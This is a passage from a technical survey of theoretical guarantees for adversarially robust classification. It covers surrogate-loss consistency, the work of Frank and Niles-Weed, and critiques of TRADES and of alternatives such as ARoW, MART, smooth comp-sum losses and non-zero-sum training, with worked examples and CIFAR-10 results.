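Meunier and colleagues objected to how these papers count errors. Awasthi and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, count a score of zero as a mistake for both labels. Under that convention, the constant zero score discussed earlier rules out consistency for every convex loss, even without an attacker. The objection does not apply to the fair-coin ball, because f_n is never zero.

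Meunier and colleagues found that, when a score of zero is assigned to one class, a continuous loss is calibrated under attack only if it is calibrated in the ordinary sense and zero does not minimise φ(α) + φ(−α). For decreasing losses that are strictly decreasing near zero, these two conditions are also sufficient.

The second condition excludes all convex losses. It also excludes any loss that is a constant plus an odd function, because φ(α) + φ(−α) is then the same at every score. The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(α), the non-convex loss that TRADES lists, is one of these. Shifting such a loss to the right can make it meet both conditions, as 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)) does for every τ > 0. Meunier and colleagues expected these shifted losses to be adversarially consistent but could not prove it.

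### A criterion for all distributions

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) settled the question in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Let C*_φ(η) be the lowest conditional surrogate risk at η, the quantity that appeared earlier as H(η). At η = 1/2 it is

C*_φ(1/2) = inf_α [½φ(α) + ½φ(−α)].

Suppose φ is nonnegative, continuous and non-increasing, and tends to zero for large arguments. Then the direct adversarial surrogate is adversarially consistent for every distribution if and only if

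C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0).

In other words, when the label is a coin toss, some confident score must have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Convex losses fail because, for every α,

½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(½α − ½α) = φ(0).

Setting α = 0 shows that C*_φ(1/2) is at most φ(0), and the two are equal when the loss is convex. In that case, the fair-coin ball gives a distribution on which consistency fails.

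To prove that the criterion is sufficient, Frank and Niles-Weed first show that it implies a constant a > 0 such that, for every η, every minimiser of the conditional risk has absolute value at least a. They then extend this bound to minimising sequences of the adversarial surrogate. Such a sequence cannot behave like f_n, which shrinks its scores so that it can cross the decision boundary with almost no increase in surrogate risk.

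The ρ-margin loss, φ_ρ(α) = min{1, max{1 − α/ρ, 0}}, passes. It equals 1 for α ≤ 0 and falls linearly to 0 at α = ρ. On a fair coin, the score ρ has an expected loss of only 1/2, which is below φ_ρ(0) = 1. On the fair-coin ball, the surrogate is 1 for every f_n and 1/2 for the constant score ρ, so the f_n are no longer a minimising sequence. The shifted sigmoid also passes, which confirms the conjecture of Meunier and colleagues. With τ = 1, its value at zero is about 0.73 and its optimum on a fair coin is 1/2.

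These losses are harder to train with. The ρ-margin loss is flat for negative arguments, so an example that the network misclassifies under attack contributes no gradient, as with the 0-1 loss. Adversarial consistency describes functions whose surrogate risk approaches the infimum, but it does not guarantee that gradient descent finds them.

### Uniqueness up to degeneracy

The criterion requires success on every possible distribution. A convex loss may still succeed on a particular one, and Frank found a condition that determines when it does.

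Describe a classifier by the set of inputs that it labels +1. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set A with

A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊂ A ⊂ A₁ ∪ A₂

is also an adversarial Bayes classifier. This means that one can relabel the inputs on which A₁ and A₂ disagree in any way without raising the robust error. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every two of them are equivalent in this sense.

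Suppose, for example, that all negative inputs lie to the left of −1, all positive inputs lie to the right of 1, and ε = 0.5. Thresholds at −0.2 and 0.3 both have robust error 0. They disagree only on inputs that no attack can reach, so the labels there don't matter and the two classifiers are equivalent.

On the fair-coin ball, "always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal. Every set of inputs lies between them, but one such set, the ball without its centre, has robust error 1, so the two classifiers are not equivalent. Both are also optimal on the paired stripes, where the Bayes classifier lies between them and has robust error 1.

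*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) assumes that the inputs have a density and that C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), which holds for every convex loss. Under these assumptions, it shows that the direct adversarial surrogate is adversarially consistent for a given distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The paper leaves open which general conditions guarantee uniqueness.

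An equivalent test uses the attacker's optimal strategy. Suppose the attacker moves each positive and negative example by at most ε, and we then choose the best classifier for the moved data. A duality theorem, first proved by Pydi and Jog, states that the highest natural optimum the attacker can force equals R*_rob. Let η*(x) be the probability of a positive label at x after an attack that achieves this maximum. Frank shows that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy exactly when some optimal attack produces η* = 1/2 with probability zero.

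In a simple example, two equally likely classes have normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 and 1. The lowest possible natural error is about 0.309. For ε = 0.25, the optimal attack moves the centres to 0.25 and 0.75, which raises the lowest possible error to about 0.401. After this attack, η* equals 1/2 only at 0.5, so convex surrogates are consistent. For ε = 0.5, the attacker can make the two distributions identical. Then η* = 1/2 everywhere, both constant classifiers have error 1/2, and consistency fails.

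Frank calls the fair-coin ball "fairly atypical", which seems reasonable for a distribution whose labels carry no information. But in the normal example, an ordinary distribution falls into the bad case when ε is large enough.

### How fast the robust error falls

Frank's 2025 paper adds rates of convergence, in three bounds for losses that are continuous, non-increasing and tend to zero.

The simplest, Theorem 12, covers distributions with R*_rob = 0. If φ(0) > 0, then

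R_rob(f) ≤ A_φ(f)/φ(0).

If an attack causes a mistake, the score has the wrong sign or is zero somewhere in the perturbation ball, so the worst-case loss is at least φ(0). The lowest surrogate risk A*_φ is also zero in this case, so the right-hand side is a multiple of the excess surrogate risk. The theorem applies whenever the two classes lie more than 2ε apart, even when φ is convex. Meunier and colleagues had already proved that any calibrated loss is consistent for such data.

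Theorem 11 allows noise. It assumes that some optimal attack on the surrogate leaves every label at least somewhat predictable, so that |η* − 1/2| ≥ m almost everywhere on the attacked data. (An optimal attack on the surrogate is also optimal against the 0-1 loss.) If C*_φ(1/2 − m) < φ(0), then

R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ (3 + √5)/2 · (A_φ(f) − A*_φ)/(φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − m)).

The constant (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.62. For a convex calibrated loss, the denominator equals ψ(2m), so the ψ-transform from the natural theory applies here too, evaluated on the attacked data.

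One of Frank's examples has inputs spread evenly over two intervals of length 1, separated by a gap of at least 2ε. The label is positive with probability 1/4 in the left interval and 3/4 in the right one. Leaving the data alone is an optimal attack, so m = 1/4 and R*_rob = 0.25. Direct calculation gives these guarantees when the excess surrogate risk is 0.02:

| Loss | φ(0) − C*_φ(1/4) | Multiplier in Theorem 11 | Ceiling on R_rob(f) − R*_rob |
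|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 0.750 | 3.49 | 0.070 |
| Hinge | 0.500 | 5.24 | 0.105 |
| Logistic (base 2) | 0.189 | 13.9 | 0.277 |
| Exponential | 0.134 | 19.5 | 0.391 |

The noise condition must hold after the attack, so clean labels in the original data are not enough. On the paired stripes, every label is certain before the attack, but the optimal attack moves each positive input onto a negative one, which makes η* = 1/2. According to Frank, it is an open problem which properties of the original data guarantee the condition when R*_rob is not zero.

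For a loss with C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), setting m = 0 gives a bound that holds for every distribution. For the ρ-margin loss, the bound's multiplier is 5.24. Frank notes that the constant may not be the best possible and cites an earlier result for this loss, in which the multiplier works out to 1.

### Why Theorem 11 holds

The proof compares f with an optimal attack, which moves a positive example x to a point x′. Negative examples work the same way. The excess robust error is the sum of two nonnegative parts, the excess error of f on the attacked data and an attack gap. The gap equals 1 if f is right at x′ but wrong elsewhere in B(x, ε), and 0 otherwise. The excess surrogate risk splits in the same way, with losses in place of errors.

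By the usual pointwise argument, the excess error on the attacked data is at most 1/Δ times the excess surrogate risk, where Δ = φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − m). If the attack gap is 0, no further step is needed.

If the gap is 1, then f(x′) is positive but some other score in the ball is zero or negative. Choose a cut-off β > 0 and consider how confident f is at x′:

- If f(x′) ≥ β, the worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0), while the loss at x′ is at most φ(β). The surrogate therefore has an attack gap of at least φ(0) − φ(β).
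- If 0 < f(x′) < β, the surrogate's attack gap may be tiny, as it is for f_n. But f then gives an unconfident score at a point where the label is predictable. The conditional surrogate risk there is at least φ(β), which exceeds its minimum by at least φ(β) − C*_φ(1/2 − m).

The two lower bounds add up to Δ, and β determines the split: tΔ for the confident case and (1 − t)Δ for the unconfident case. In units of 1/Δ, the required multiplier is 1/t in the confident case and 1 + 1/(1 − t) in the unconfident case, where the same surrogate excess must cover both the error on the attacked data and the attack gap. These multipliers are equal when t² − 3t + 1 = 0, which gives t = (3 − √5)/2 and 1/t = (3 + √5)/2.

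The argument fails for a convex loss on the fair-coin ball because m = 0 there, so Δ = 0 and an unconfident score incurs no extra loss.

### Noise arbitrarily close to a coin toss

In the normal example with ε = 0.25, η* passes continuously through 1/2, so no positive m satisfies the noise condition. Theorem 13 covers such cases for losses with C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), as long as the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

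The bound depends on how much of the attacked data lies near a coin toss. Let G be the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the probability that |η* − 1/2| ≤ z. For an excess surrogate risk v, set u = ψ⁻¹(v/6), with v/6 capped at φ(0). When G(u) is small, the theorem gives

R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ 6u + 6 min{1, √(−2e G(u) ln(2G(u)))}.

Uniqueness ensures that G(u) tends to zero with u, so the bound does too, but in practice it can be extremely weak. For the normal example, Frank's estimate gives G(z) ≤ 32z. With the hinge loss, an excess surrogate risk of 0.0001 then bounds the excess robust error by about 0.85, which is uninformative because the excess robust error can't exceed 0.60 in this example. An excess surrogate risk of 0.000001 lowers the bound to about 0.11. Replacing 32 with the exact slope of G at zero, about 6.2, roughly halves both figures. Frank attributes the factor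 of 1/6 inside ψ⁻¹ to the method of proof and leaves open whether any of the three bounds is optimal.

### The place of TRADES in this literature

These theorists say little about TRADES. Bao and colleagues note in one sentence that its bound on robust error uses classical calibration and contains a term one has to approximate numerically. A preprint of the paper by Awasthi and colleagues cites TRADES only for the tension between accuracy and robustness. Meunier and colleagues do not cite it, and Frank and Niles-Weed leave it out of their survey of related work.

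The criterion C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), the uniqueness condition and Frank's three bounds all concern A_φ, not the TRADES objective. A minimising sequence for one objective need not minimise the other, so the failure of convex losses on the fair-coin ball does not show that TRADES fails there, and Frank's guarantees do not automatically apply to TRADES. A comparable result for TRADES would have to bound R_rob(f) − R*_rob in terms of the gap between the TRADES objective at f and its minimum, and the 2019 theorem does not provide such a bound.

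## The reformers' case: change the penalty or the target

Several groups agree with Zhang and colleagues that a training loss should have a proven link to robust error, but they would change the loss. Some reweight the boundary penalty. Others replace the loss with one whose guarantee covers a restricted set of classifiers, or redefine either the robust error or the attack.

Most of these proposals cover more than two classes. The network gives every class a score and converts the scores into probabilities, with p_k(x) the probability of class k at input x. The KL form of TRADES minimises the average of

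−log p_Y(X) + w · KL(p(X) ‖ p(X′)),

where X′ is the attacked input. The first term is the cross-entropy loss. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_k p_k(X) log(p_k(X)/p_k(X′)), which is zero when the two predictions agree. The weight w plays the part of 1/λ, so a larger w puts more emphasis on robustness.

### ARoW

The TRADES proof bounds the boundary error by the probability that an attacker can change the label, even if the clean prediction was already wrong. Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, tighten this step. Let z(x) be a point in B(x, ε) with a different predicted label from x, if there is one, and any point of the ball otherwise. Their Theorem 3.1 states

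R_rob(f) ≤ R_nat(f) + Pr[z(X) and X get different labels, and p_Y(z(X)) < 1/2].

To prove it, take an input x that counts towards the boundary error. The network labels x correctly and z(x) differently, so it is wrong at z(x). The true class is not the predicted one there, so its probability is below 1/2. (In an exact tie it can equal 1/2, which the strict inequality misses.)

With two classes and no ties, the bound equals the robust error. If an attack changes the predicted label and leaves the true class with a probability below 1/2, the clean prediction must have been correct, so no error is counted twice. In the five-point example, the extra condition reduces the figure from 0.20, which includes all possible flips, to 0.16, the true boundary error. With three or more classes, some double counting remains because an attack can change one wrong label to another.

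To obtain a loss they can train, Yang and colleagues replace the condition p_Y < 1/2 by the factor 2(1 − p_Y), which is above 1 whenever the condition holds. They replace the label change by the KL divergence. The result is ARoW, short for Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization:

−log p_Y(X) + 2w · KL(p(X) ‖ p(X′)) · (1 − p_Y(X′)).

In practice the first term also uses label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others.

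At the same w, ARoW penalises an input 1.6 times as heavily as TRADES if the true class has probability 0.2 under attack, but 0.2 times as heavily if it has probability 0.9. But the experiments did not use the same w. For their larger CIFAR-10 network, Yang and colleagues set w to 3 for ARoW and 6 for TRADES. The ARoW weight is then 6(1 − p_Y(X′)), which never exceeds the TRADES weight of 6. In this setting, ARoW mainly relaxes the penalty on inputs that already withstand the attack, which could explain part of its higher clean accuracy.

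A defender of TRADES can point out that the tighter inequality does not carry over to the loss used in training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the KL divergence is not an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so their final objective does not bound the robust error. The new factor also depends on the label Y, so ARoW needs a label or a guess at one, while TRADES can compute its penalty on unlabelled inputs.

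### MART

Wang and colleagues had already proposed a weighted penalty in 2020, in a method called MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training). As Yang and colleagues present it, MART minimises

−log p_Y(X′) − log(1 − max_{k≠Y} p_k(X′)) + w · KL(p(X) ‖ p(X′)) · (1 − p_Y(X)).

The first two terms are a loss on the attacked input, so MART is closer to standard adversarial training than to TRADES. It weights its penalty most heavily where the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean input.

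MART's objective is an upper bound on the robust error, as long as the attack finds a misclassified point whenever one exists. If the network misclassifies X′, some other class has a probability m of at least p_Y(X′). Then p_Y(X′) is at most the smaller of m and 1 − m, so p_Y(X′)(1 − m) is at most 1/4, and the first two terms of the objective add up to at least ln 4, or about 1.39. The weighted penalty contributes nothing to this guarantee. MART does not tighten any step of the TRADES proof, because it does not start from the split into natural and boundary error.

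Yang and colleagues argue that MART puts its weight in the wrong place. Boundary error only involves inputs that the network classifies correctly, and they offer a second theorem that suggests the weight p_Y(X) instead of 1 − p_Y(X):

R_rob(f) ≤ R_nat(f) + 2E[p_Y(X), counted only where an attacker can change the label].

This holds for two classes but fails for more. Suppose the network correctly classifies a single input, giving the true class a probability of 0.4 and every other class less, and an attacker can change the prediction. The robust error is 1, but the right-hand side is 0.8. Replacing the 2 with the number of classes, K, fixes the inequality, because the predicted class always has a probability of at least 1/K.

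They also trained a network with the weight p_Y(X), and it beat MART on clean images and against three of four attacks. However, this network used a loss on clean inputs, while MART uses the corresponding loss on attacked inputs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight.

### Guarantees for a restricted set of classifiers

The guarantees of Bartlett and colleagues and of Frank compare a classifier with the best measurable function, but training searches only a smaller set H, such as the networks with a certain architecture. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) develops H-consistency bounds, which bound the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest error in H in terms of the gap between its surrogate risk and the lowest surrogate risk in H.

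Zhong reports that, under mild assumptions on H, no useful adversarial bound of this kind exists for the direct adversarial surrogate with a convex or sigmoid loss.

Two papers from 2023 build training losses on such bounds. Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced smooth adversarial losses in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*. Mao, Mohri and Zhong developed a version for comp-sum losses, a family that includes cross-entropy, in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*.

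Their analysis starts from a loss that is hard to train. Let h_k(x) be the score of class k, and let φ_ρ be the ρ-margin loss from the previous section. The adversarial comp-sum loss of h at (x, y) is

max_{x′ ∈ B(x, ε)} Φ_τ(Σ_{k≠y} φ_ρ(h_y(x′) − h_k(x′))),

where Φ_τ(u) = ((1 + u)^{1−τ} − 1)/(1 − τ), or log(1 + u) if τ = 1. Write S(h) for the average of this loss, and S*(H) and R*_rob(H) for the lowest surrogate risk and lowest robust error in H. Theorem 5.2 of Mao and colleagues states

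R_rob(h) − R*_rob(H) ≤ Φ_τ(1) · [S(h) − S*(H) + M_S(H)] − M_rob(H).

The theorem assumes that H treats all classes alike. It also assumes that, for every x, H contains a function that ranks the classes in the same order throughout B(x, ε) and keeps their scores at least ρ apart.

The factor Φ_τ(1) appears to be inverted. If there are two classes, τ = 1, and h misclassifies a single input whose label is certain, then S(h) = log 2 ≈ 0.69. Both gaps and both optima are zero, so the theorem would require 1 ≤ 0.48. With the factor 1/Φ_τ(1), the two sides are equal.

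The terms M_S(H) and M_rob(H) are minimizability gaps. A gap is the lowest average loss that a single member of H can reach, minus the average one would reach by choosing the best member separately for every input. With two classes, the separate choice can give the whole ball around x its likelier label, and the remaining error averages to the natural optimum, so

M_rob(H) = R*_rob(H) − R*_nat.

Mao and colleagues write that the gaps are zero "in most common cases", but this gap is zero only if the two optima coincide. It is 1/2 on the paired stripes, even when H contains all measurable functions.

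Moving M_rob(H) to the left-hand side turns that side into R_rob(h) − R*_nat, the quantity that the TRADES theorem bounds. For two classes, the bracket on the right equals S(h) − Φ_τ(1)R*_nat by the same argument. With the corrected factor, R*_nat then cancels, and the theorem reduces to a plain upper bound:

R_rob(h) ≤ S(h)/Φ_τ(1).

This loss still leads to the kind of guarantee that the consistency theorists want. Suppose H allows scores to be multiplied by any positive constant. As that constant grows, the surrogate risk of a classifier falls to Φ_τ(1) times its robust error, ties aside. Hence S*(H) = Φ_τ(1)R*_rob(H), and subtracting the optima gives

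R_rob(h) − R*_rob(H) ≤ (S(h) − S*(H))/Φ_τ(1).

TRADES has no such result. But Mao and colleagues train a different loss, because φ_ρ is difficult to optimise.

### The smooth loss used in training

The trained loss is an upper bound on the adversarial comp-sum loss. It adds a clean comp-sum loss, computed from the scores divided by ρ, to a penalty on changes in the scores:

clean loss + ν · max_{x′ ∈ B(x, ε)} ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖₂.

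Here Δ(x) lists the differences between the true class's score and every other score. The penalty resembles the one in adversarial logit pairing, but the sum of the clean loss and the penalty has a guarantee that the pairing term alone lacks. If an attack changes a correct prediction, then either the clean margin was small, which makes the clean loss large, or the scores changed a lot, which makes the penalty large.

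With two classes and τ = ρ = ν = 1, an attack that moves the score difference from 0.1 to −0.1 gives a loss of 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.84, which is above the required log 2. An attack that moves the difference from 5 to 3 leaves the label unchanged but gives a loss of about 2.01. A defender of TRADES can therefore object, as with logit pairing, that the penalty discourages harmless changes in confident scores.

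The guarantee for the smooth loss, Corollary 5.3, is also weaker than Theorem 5.2. Its right-hand side includes the smooth risk of h but still subtracts S*(H), the optimum of the other loss, so minimising the smooth loss does not necessarily bring it to zero.

On the fair-coin ball with the settings above, f₁₀₀₀ has a lower smooth risk than the constant score 1 (about 0.695 against 0.813) but twice the robust error. As n grows, the smooth risk of f_n tends to log 2, the lowest possible value. So the smooth loss is not adversarially consistent over all measurable functions, for the same reason that the convex direct surrogates are not.

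The derivation requires ν to be at least √(n − 1)/ρ for n classes. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ρ = 1, ν must be at least 3. Mao and colleagues set both ρ and ν to 1 in their experiments, so their derivation does not cover the networks they trained.

### A different robust error

Pang and colleagues (2022) change the target itself in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*. Ordinary robust error compares the prediction at x′ with the label at x, even if the correct label at x′ is different. Their self-consistent robust error compares it with the correct label probabilities at x′. If q(x) denotes the true label probabilities and D measures the difference between two probability vectors, it is

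E max_{x′ ∈ B(X, ε)} D(q(x′), p(x′)).

A network that predicts the true probabilities everywhere has zero error by this measure, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. On the striped distribution, the Bayes classifier has zero error by this measure, although its ordinary robust error is 1.

The difficulty is that the training data do not reveal q(x′) at attacked inputs. If D satisfies the triangle inequality, one can avoid q(x′) in training, because

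D(q(x′), p(x′)) ≤ D(q(x), p(x′)) + D(q(x′), q(x)).

The last term does not depend on the network, so training can focus on the first one. The KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, and Pang and colleagues replace it with distance measures that do.

A defender of TRADES would say that this replaces the original problem instead of solving it better. The two errors differ only where the true label probabilities change within distance ε. In photographs, that should rarely happen if the perturbations are too small for a person to notice. Where it does happen, someone who wants stable predictions may still prefer the ordinary robust error.

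### A non-zero-sum game

Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game, because the attacker maximises the same loss that the network minimises. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker needs a different objective. This shared loss is a surrogate that upper-bounds the classification error, and maximising it need not produce an error.

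Their example has ten classes and an attacker who can reach two points. At the first, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each, so it still classifies the input correctly. At the second, it gives the true class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. The cross-entropy in base 2 is about 3.18 at the first point and 1.03 at the second, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first point and misses the error at the second.

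Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximise the negative margin, the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true class:

minimise E ℓ(f(X′), Y), where X′ maximises max_{k≠Y} [f_k(x′) − f_Y(x′)] over B(X, ε).

Their Proposition 1 shows that this attacker finds a mistake whenever one exists. If the maximum is positive, a wrong class scores higher than the true one; if it is zero or less, no wrong class can. In practice, they run a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keep the best result, a procedure they call BETA.

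If ℓ is at least 1 on every mistake, as base-2 cross-entropy is, then

R_rob(f) ≤ E ℓ(f(X′), Y) ≤ E max_{x′ ∈ B(X, ε)} ℓ(f(x′), Y).

The new objective therefore gives a tighter upper bound than the direct adversarial surrogate. Robey and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the usual approach "voids all guarantees" on robustness, because the inequalities show that the direct surrogate still bounds the robust error if training finds the true maximum. A surrogate attack is less reliable as a test of a finished network, because it can miss mistakes.

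The objection does not apply with two classes, because cross-entropy then rises as the margin falls, so both attackers choose the same point. It also does not apply to the margin form of TRADES with a decreasing φ, whose attacker minimises f(x′)f(x) and so finds a change of sign if there is one. The objection may apply to the KL form with more than two classes, but it does not affect the 2019 theorem.

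Robey and colleagues also write that BETA avoids approximating a divergence term, "which leads to non-calibration of the TRADES objective". They say this in a single sentence of their survey of related work and give no argument for it. A defender of TRADES can reply that its theorem uses only the calibration of φ on clean inputs and does not state that the whole objective is calibrated.

The charge also applies to Robey and colleagues' own proposal. With two classes and cross-entropy, their non-zero-sum objective is the direct adversarial surrogate with a convex loss. Awasthi and colleagues proved that this surrogate is not calibrated for robust error. Robey and colleagues leave a consistency analysis of BETA to future work.

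### Accuracy compared with TRADES

All three groups report higher accuracy for their own methods than for TRADES. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, for attacks that can shift each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks, and APGD is an adaptive gradient attack like those in the suite. The non-zero-sum network and TRADES both use ten attack steps in training.

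| Method | Measured by | Network | TRADES, clean / attacked | Method, clean / attacked | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARoW | Yang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.86 / 54.31 | 87.65 / 55.15 | AutoAttack |
| MART | Yang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | 85.86 / 54.31 | 83.17 / 51.84 | AutoAttack |
| Smooth comp-sum | Mao and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.34 / 57.05 | 86.16 / 57.77 | AutoAttack |
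| Non-zero-sum | Robey and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 81.64 / 43.34 | 85.37 / 44.32 | APGD |

The gains under attack are about one percentage point or less, so other choices in training can matter as much as the loss. ARoW's lead under attack depends on averaging the network's weights over the later part of training. Without averaging, TRADES reached 53.16% under AutoAttack and ARoW 52.95%, although ARoW kept a lead of about two points on clean images. Label smoothing matters less, since ARoW led under attack by 0.70 points without it and by 0.49 points when Yang and colleagues used it for both methods. Yang and colleagues also chose the final networks by accuracy on attacked test images, which makes all their figures somewhat optimistic.

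ARoW's advantage was more convincing on a smaller network, ResNet-18, where they varied w. At the same clean accuracy as TRADES, ARoW was 1.7 points more accurate under AutoAttack. At the same accuracy under attack, it was 2.9 points more accurate on clean images. The improvement also occurred where the reweighting should produce it. On the larger network, the number of test images that withstood a gradient attack rose by 12.6% in the least robust group and by 0.1% in the most robust one.

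MART's results depend on the attack. Against a 20-step gradient attack it beat TRADES by about one point, but under AutoAttack it fell 2.5 points behind. Yang and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which the gradients become too small to guide an attack to the model's mistakes. On CIFAR-100, MART was slightly ahead of TRADES even under AutoAttack.

Mao and colleagues followed the training procedure of a 2020 study by Gowal and colleagues and compared their networks with that study's TRADES results. Their loss beat TRADES by 0.6 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack on all three CIFAR-10 networks they tried, and it also did better on CIFAR-100 and on a set of house-number photographs.

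Robey and colleagues put more emphasis on robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks during training and then declines. Between the best and last checkpoints, accuracy under APGD fell from 43.34% to 41.33% for TRADES, but only from 44.32% to 44.12% for their network. Stopping TRADES early avoids most of that loss. Their TRADES baseline also looks weak, because Yang and colleagues trained the same type of network with TRADES and weight averaging and measured 49.63% under the full AutoAttack suite.

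## Which optimum the bound refers to

The TRADES theorem compares a classifier's robust error with the natural optimum, R*_nat. No classifier has a robust error below R*_rob, so every f satisfies

right-hand side of the theorem ≥ R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≥ R*_rob − R*_nat.

The bound therefore cannot be smaller than R*_rob − R*_nat. This difference depends only on the data distribution and ε, so training cannot lower it. In binary classification it is at most 1/2, because a constant classifier has no boundary error and one of the two constant classifiers is wrong at most half the time.

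The theorem still bounds robust error when the floor is high. But its right-hand side is then a poor guide to how much a classifier could improve, because part of it would remain even for the best possible classifier.

### Three distributions

On the striped distribution of Zhang and colleagues, with the stripes in complete pairs, R*_nat = 0 and R*_rob = 1/2, so the floor is as high as it can be. The always-positive classifier is optimal under attack. If it gives every input a score of 1, its hinge loss is 0 on the positive half of the data and 2 on the negative half, so R_φ(f) = 1, while R*_φ = 0. For the hinge loss, ψ⁻¹(v) = v, so the first term of the bound is 1. The boundary penalty is φ(1/λ), which is 0 if λ is at most 1.

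The right-hand side is then 1, while R_rob(f) − R*_nat is 1/2. Since R*_nat = 0, the theorem only guarantees that the robust error is at most 1, which is true of any classifier. Half of the bound's value is R*_rob, the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve here, and the other half arises because the hinge loss is 2 for each of these mistakes rather than 1. The classifier's excess robust error over R*_rob is 0.

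In the second example, two equally likely classes have normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, and ε = 0.5. The Bayes classifier puts its threshold at 0 and has a natural error of about 0.159. Under attack, it gets a positive example right only if the example lies above 0.5, so its robust error is about 0.309. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can shift every positive example left by 0.5 and every negative example right by 0.5. This moves the means to 0.5 and −0.5, where the lowest possible natural error is also about 0.309.

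The same threshold is thus optimal for both errors, yet the floor is 0.150. If the classifier scores 1 on one side of the threshold and −1 on the other, the excess hinge risk is 0 and the boundary error is 0.150, so the first line of the theorem holds with equality. The remaining 0.150 comes from the data, so a better classifier could not remove it.

The third distribution is the pair of noisy intervals from Frank, where labels are positive with probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right. Let the gap between the intervals be wider than 2ε, and let f be −1 to the left of the gap's midpoint and 1 to the right. An attacker cannot change any prediction, so R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) = 0.25, and both optima are 0.25. The hinge risk of f is 0.5, which is the lowest any function can achieve. If λ is at most 1, the penalty is 0, and so is the right-hand side of the theorem.

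| Distribution | R*_nat | R*_rob | Floor | First line of the theorem, for the classifier above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two Gaussians, ε = 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Separated noisy clusters | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

### When the two optima coincide

The natural optimum can be the wrong reference point even when the labels are free of noise. The stripes have the highest possible floor, although every label there is certain. The floor can also be 0 when labels are noisy, as in the clusters, where a quarter of the labels go against the majority.

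The key condition is R*_rob = R*_nat. If it holds, any adversarial Bayes classifier f satisfies R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f) = R*_nat. Since R_nat(f) cannot be below R*_nat, f must also be a Bayes classifier, with boundary error 0. Conversely, if a Bayes classifier has no boundary error, its robust error is R*_nat, so the two optima are equal.

This requires inputs where +1 is the likelier label to lie more than 2ε away from inputs where −1 is likelier, apart from a set of probability zero. If two such inputs were closer, their perturbation balls would share a point, and f's label at that point would be the less likely one for one of the two inputs. The condition is also sufficient when no input has equally likely labels, because f can then give every point in each ball the likelier label of the ball's centre.

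If both optima were known, one could subtract the floor from both sides of the theorem and obtain

R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ right-hand side − (R*_rob − R*_nat).

This is the kind of bound that consistency theorists want. The first line then gives 0 for the Gaussians, which is correct, but it still gives 1/2 for the always-positive classifier on the stripes, where the true excess is 0. The correction is seldom usable, because the optima for real data are unknown. When H contains all measurable functions, the floor is the minimizability gap M_rob(H). If the floor were zero for the data people care about, the correction would be unnecessary.

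### Separation in image data

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. (This Yang is not the author of ARoW. Hongyang Zhang, the first author of the TRADES paper, is a co-author.) For each training image and each test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. Distance is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances, along with 2ε, which those distances must exceed.

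| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, though on SVHN the margin is only about 50%. The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 training examples, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

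If the same image appears once with each label, every classifier gets one of the two copies wrong, with or without an attacker. Exact duplicates like this raise both optima equally and leave the floor unchanged. They are also rare. *OCCAM* (2024) reports none in CIFAR-10, 3 in 20,000 images from CIFAR-100 and 8 in 40,000 from ImageNet. An image that lies close to another class without being a duplicate can raise the floor, because a classifier can label both images correctly when there is no attacker but may be unable to when there is one.

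Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they prove that such a distribution has a classifier with no robust error at radius r. With two classes, the classifier takes the sign of

f(x) = [dist(x, negative class) − dist(x, positive class)]/(2r).

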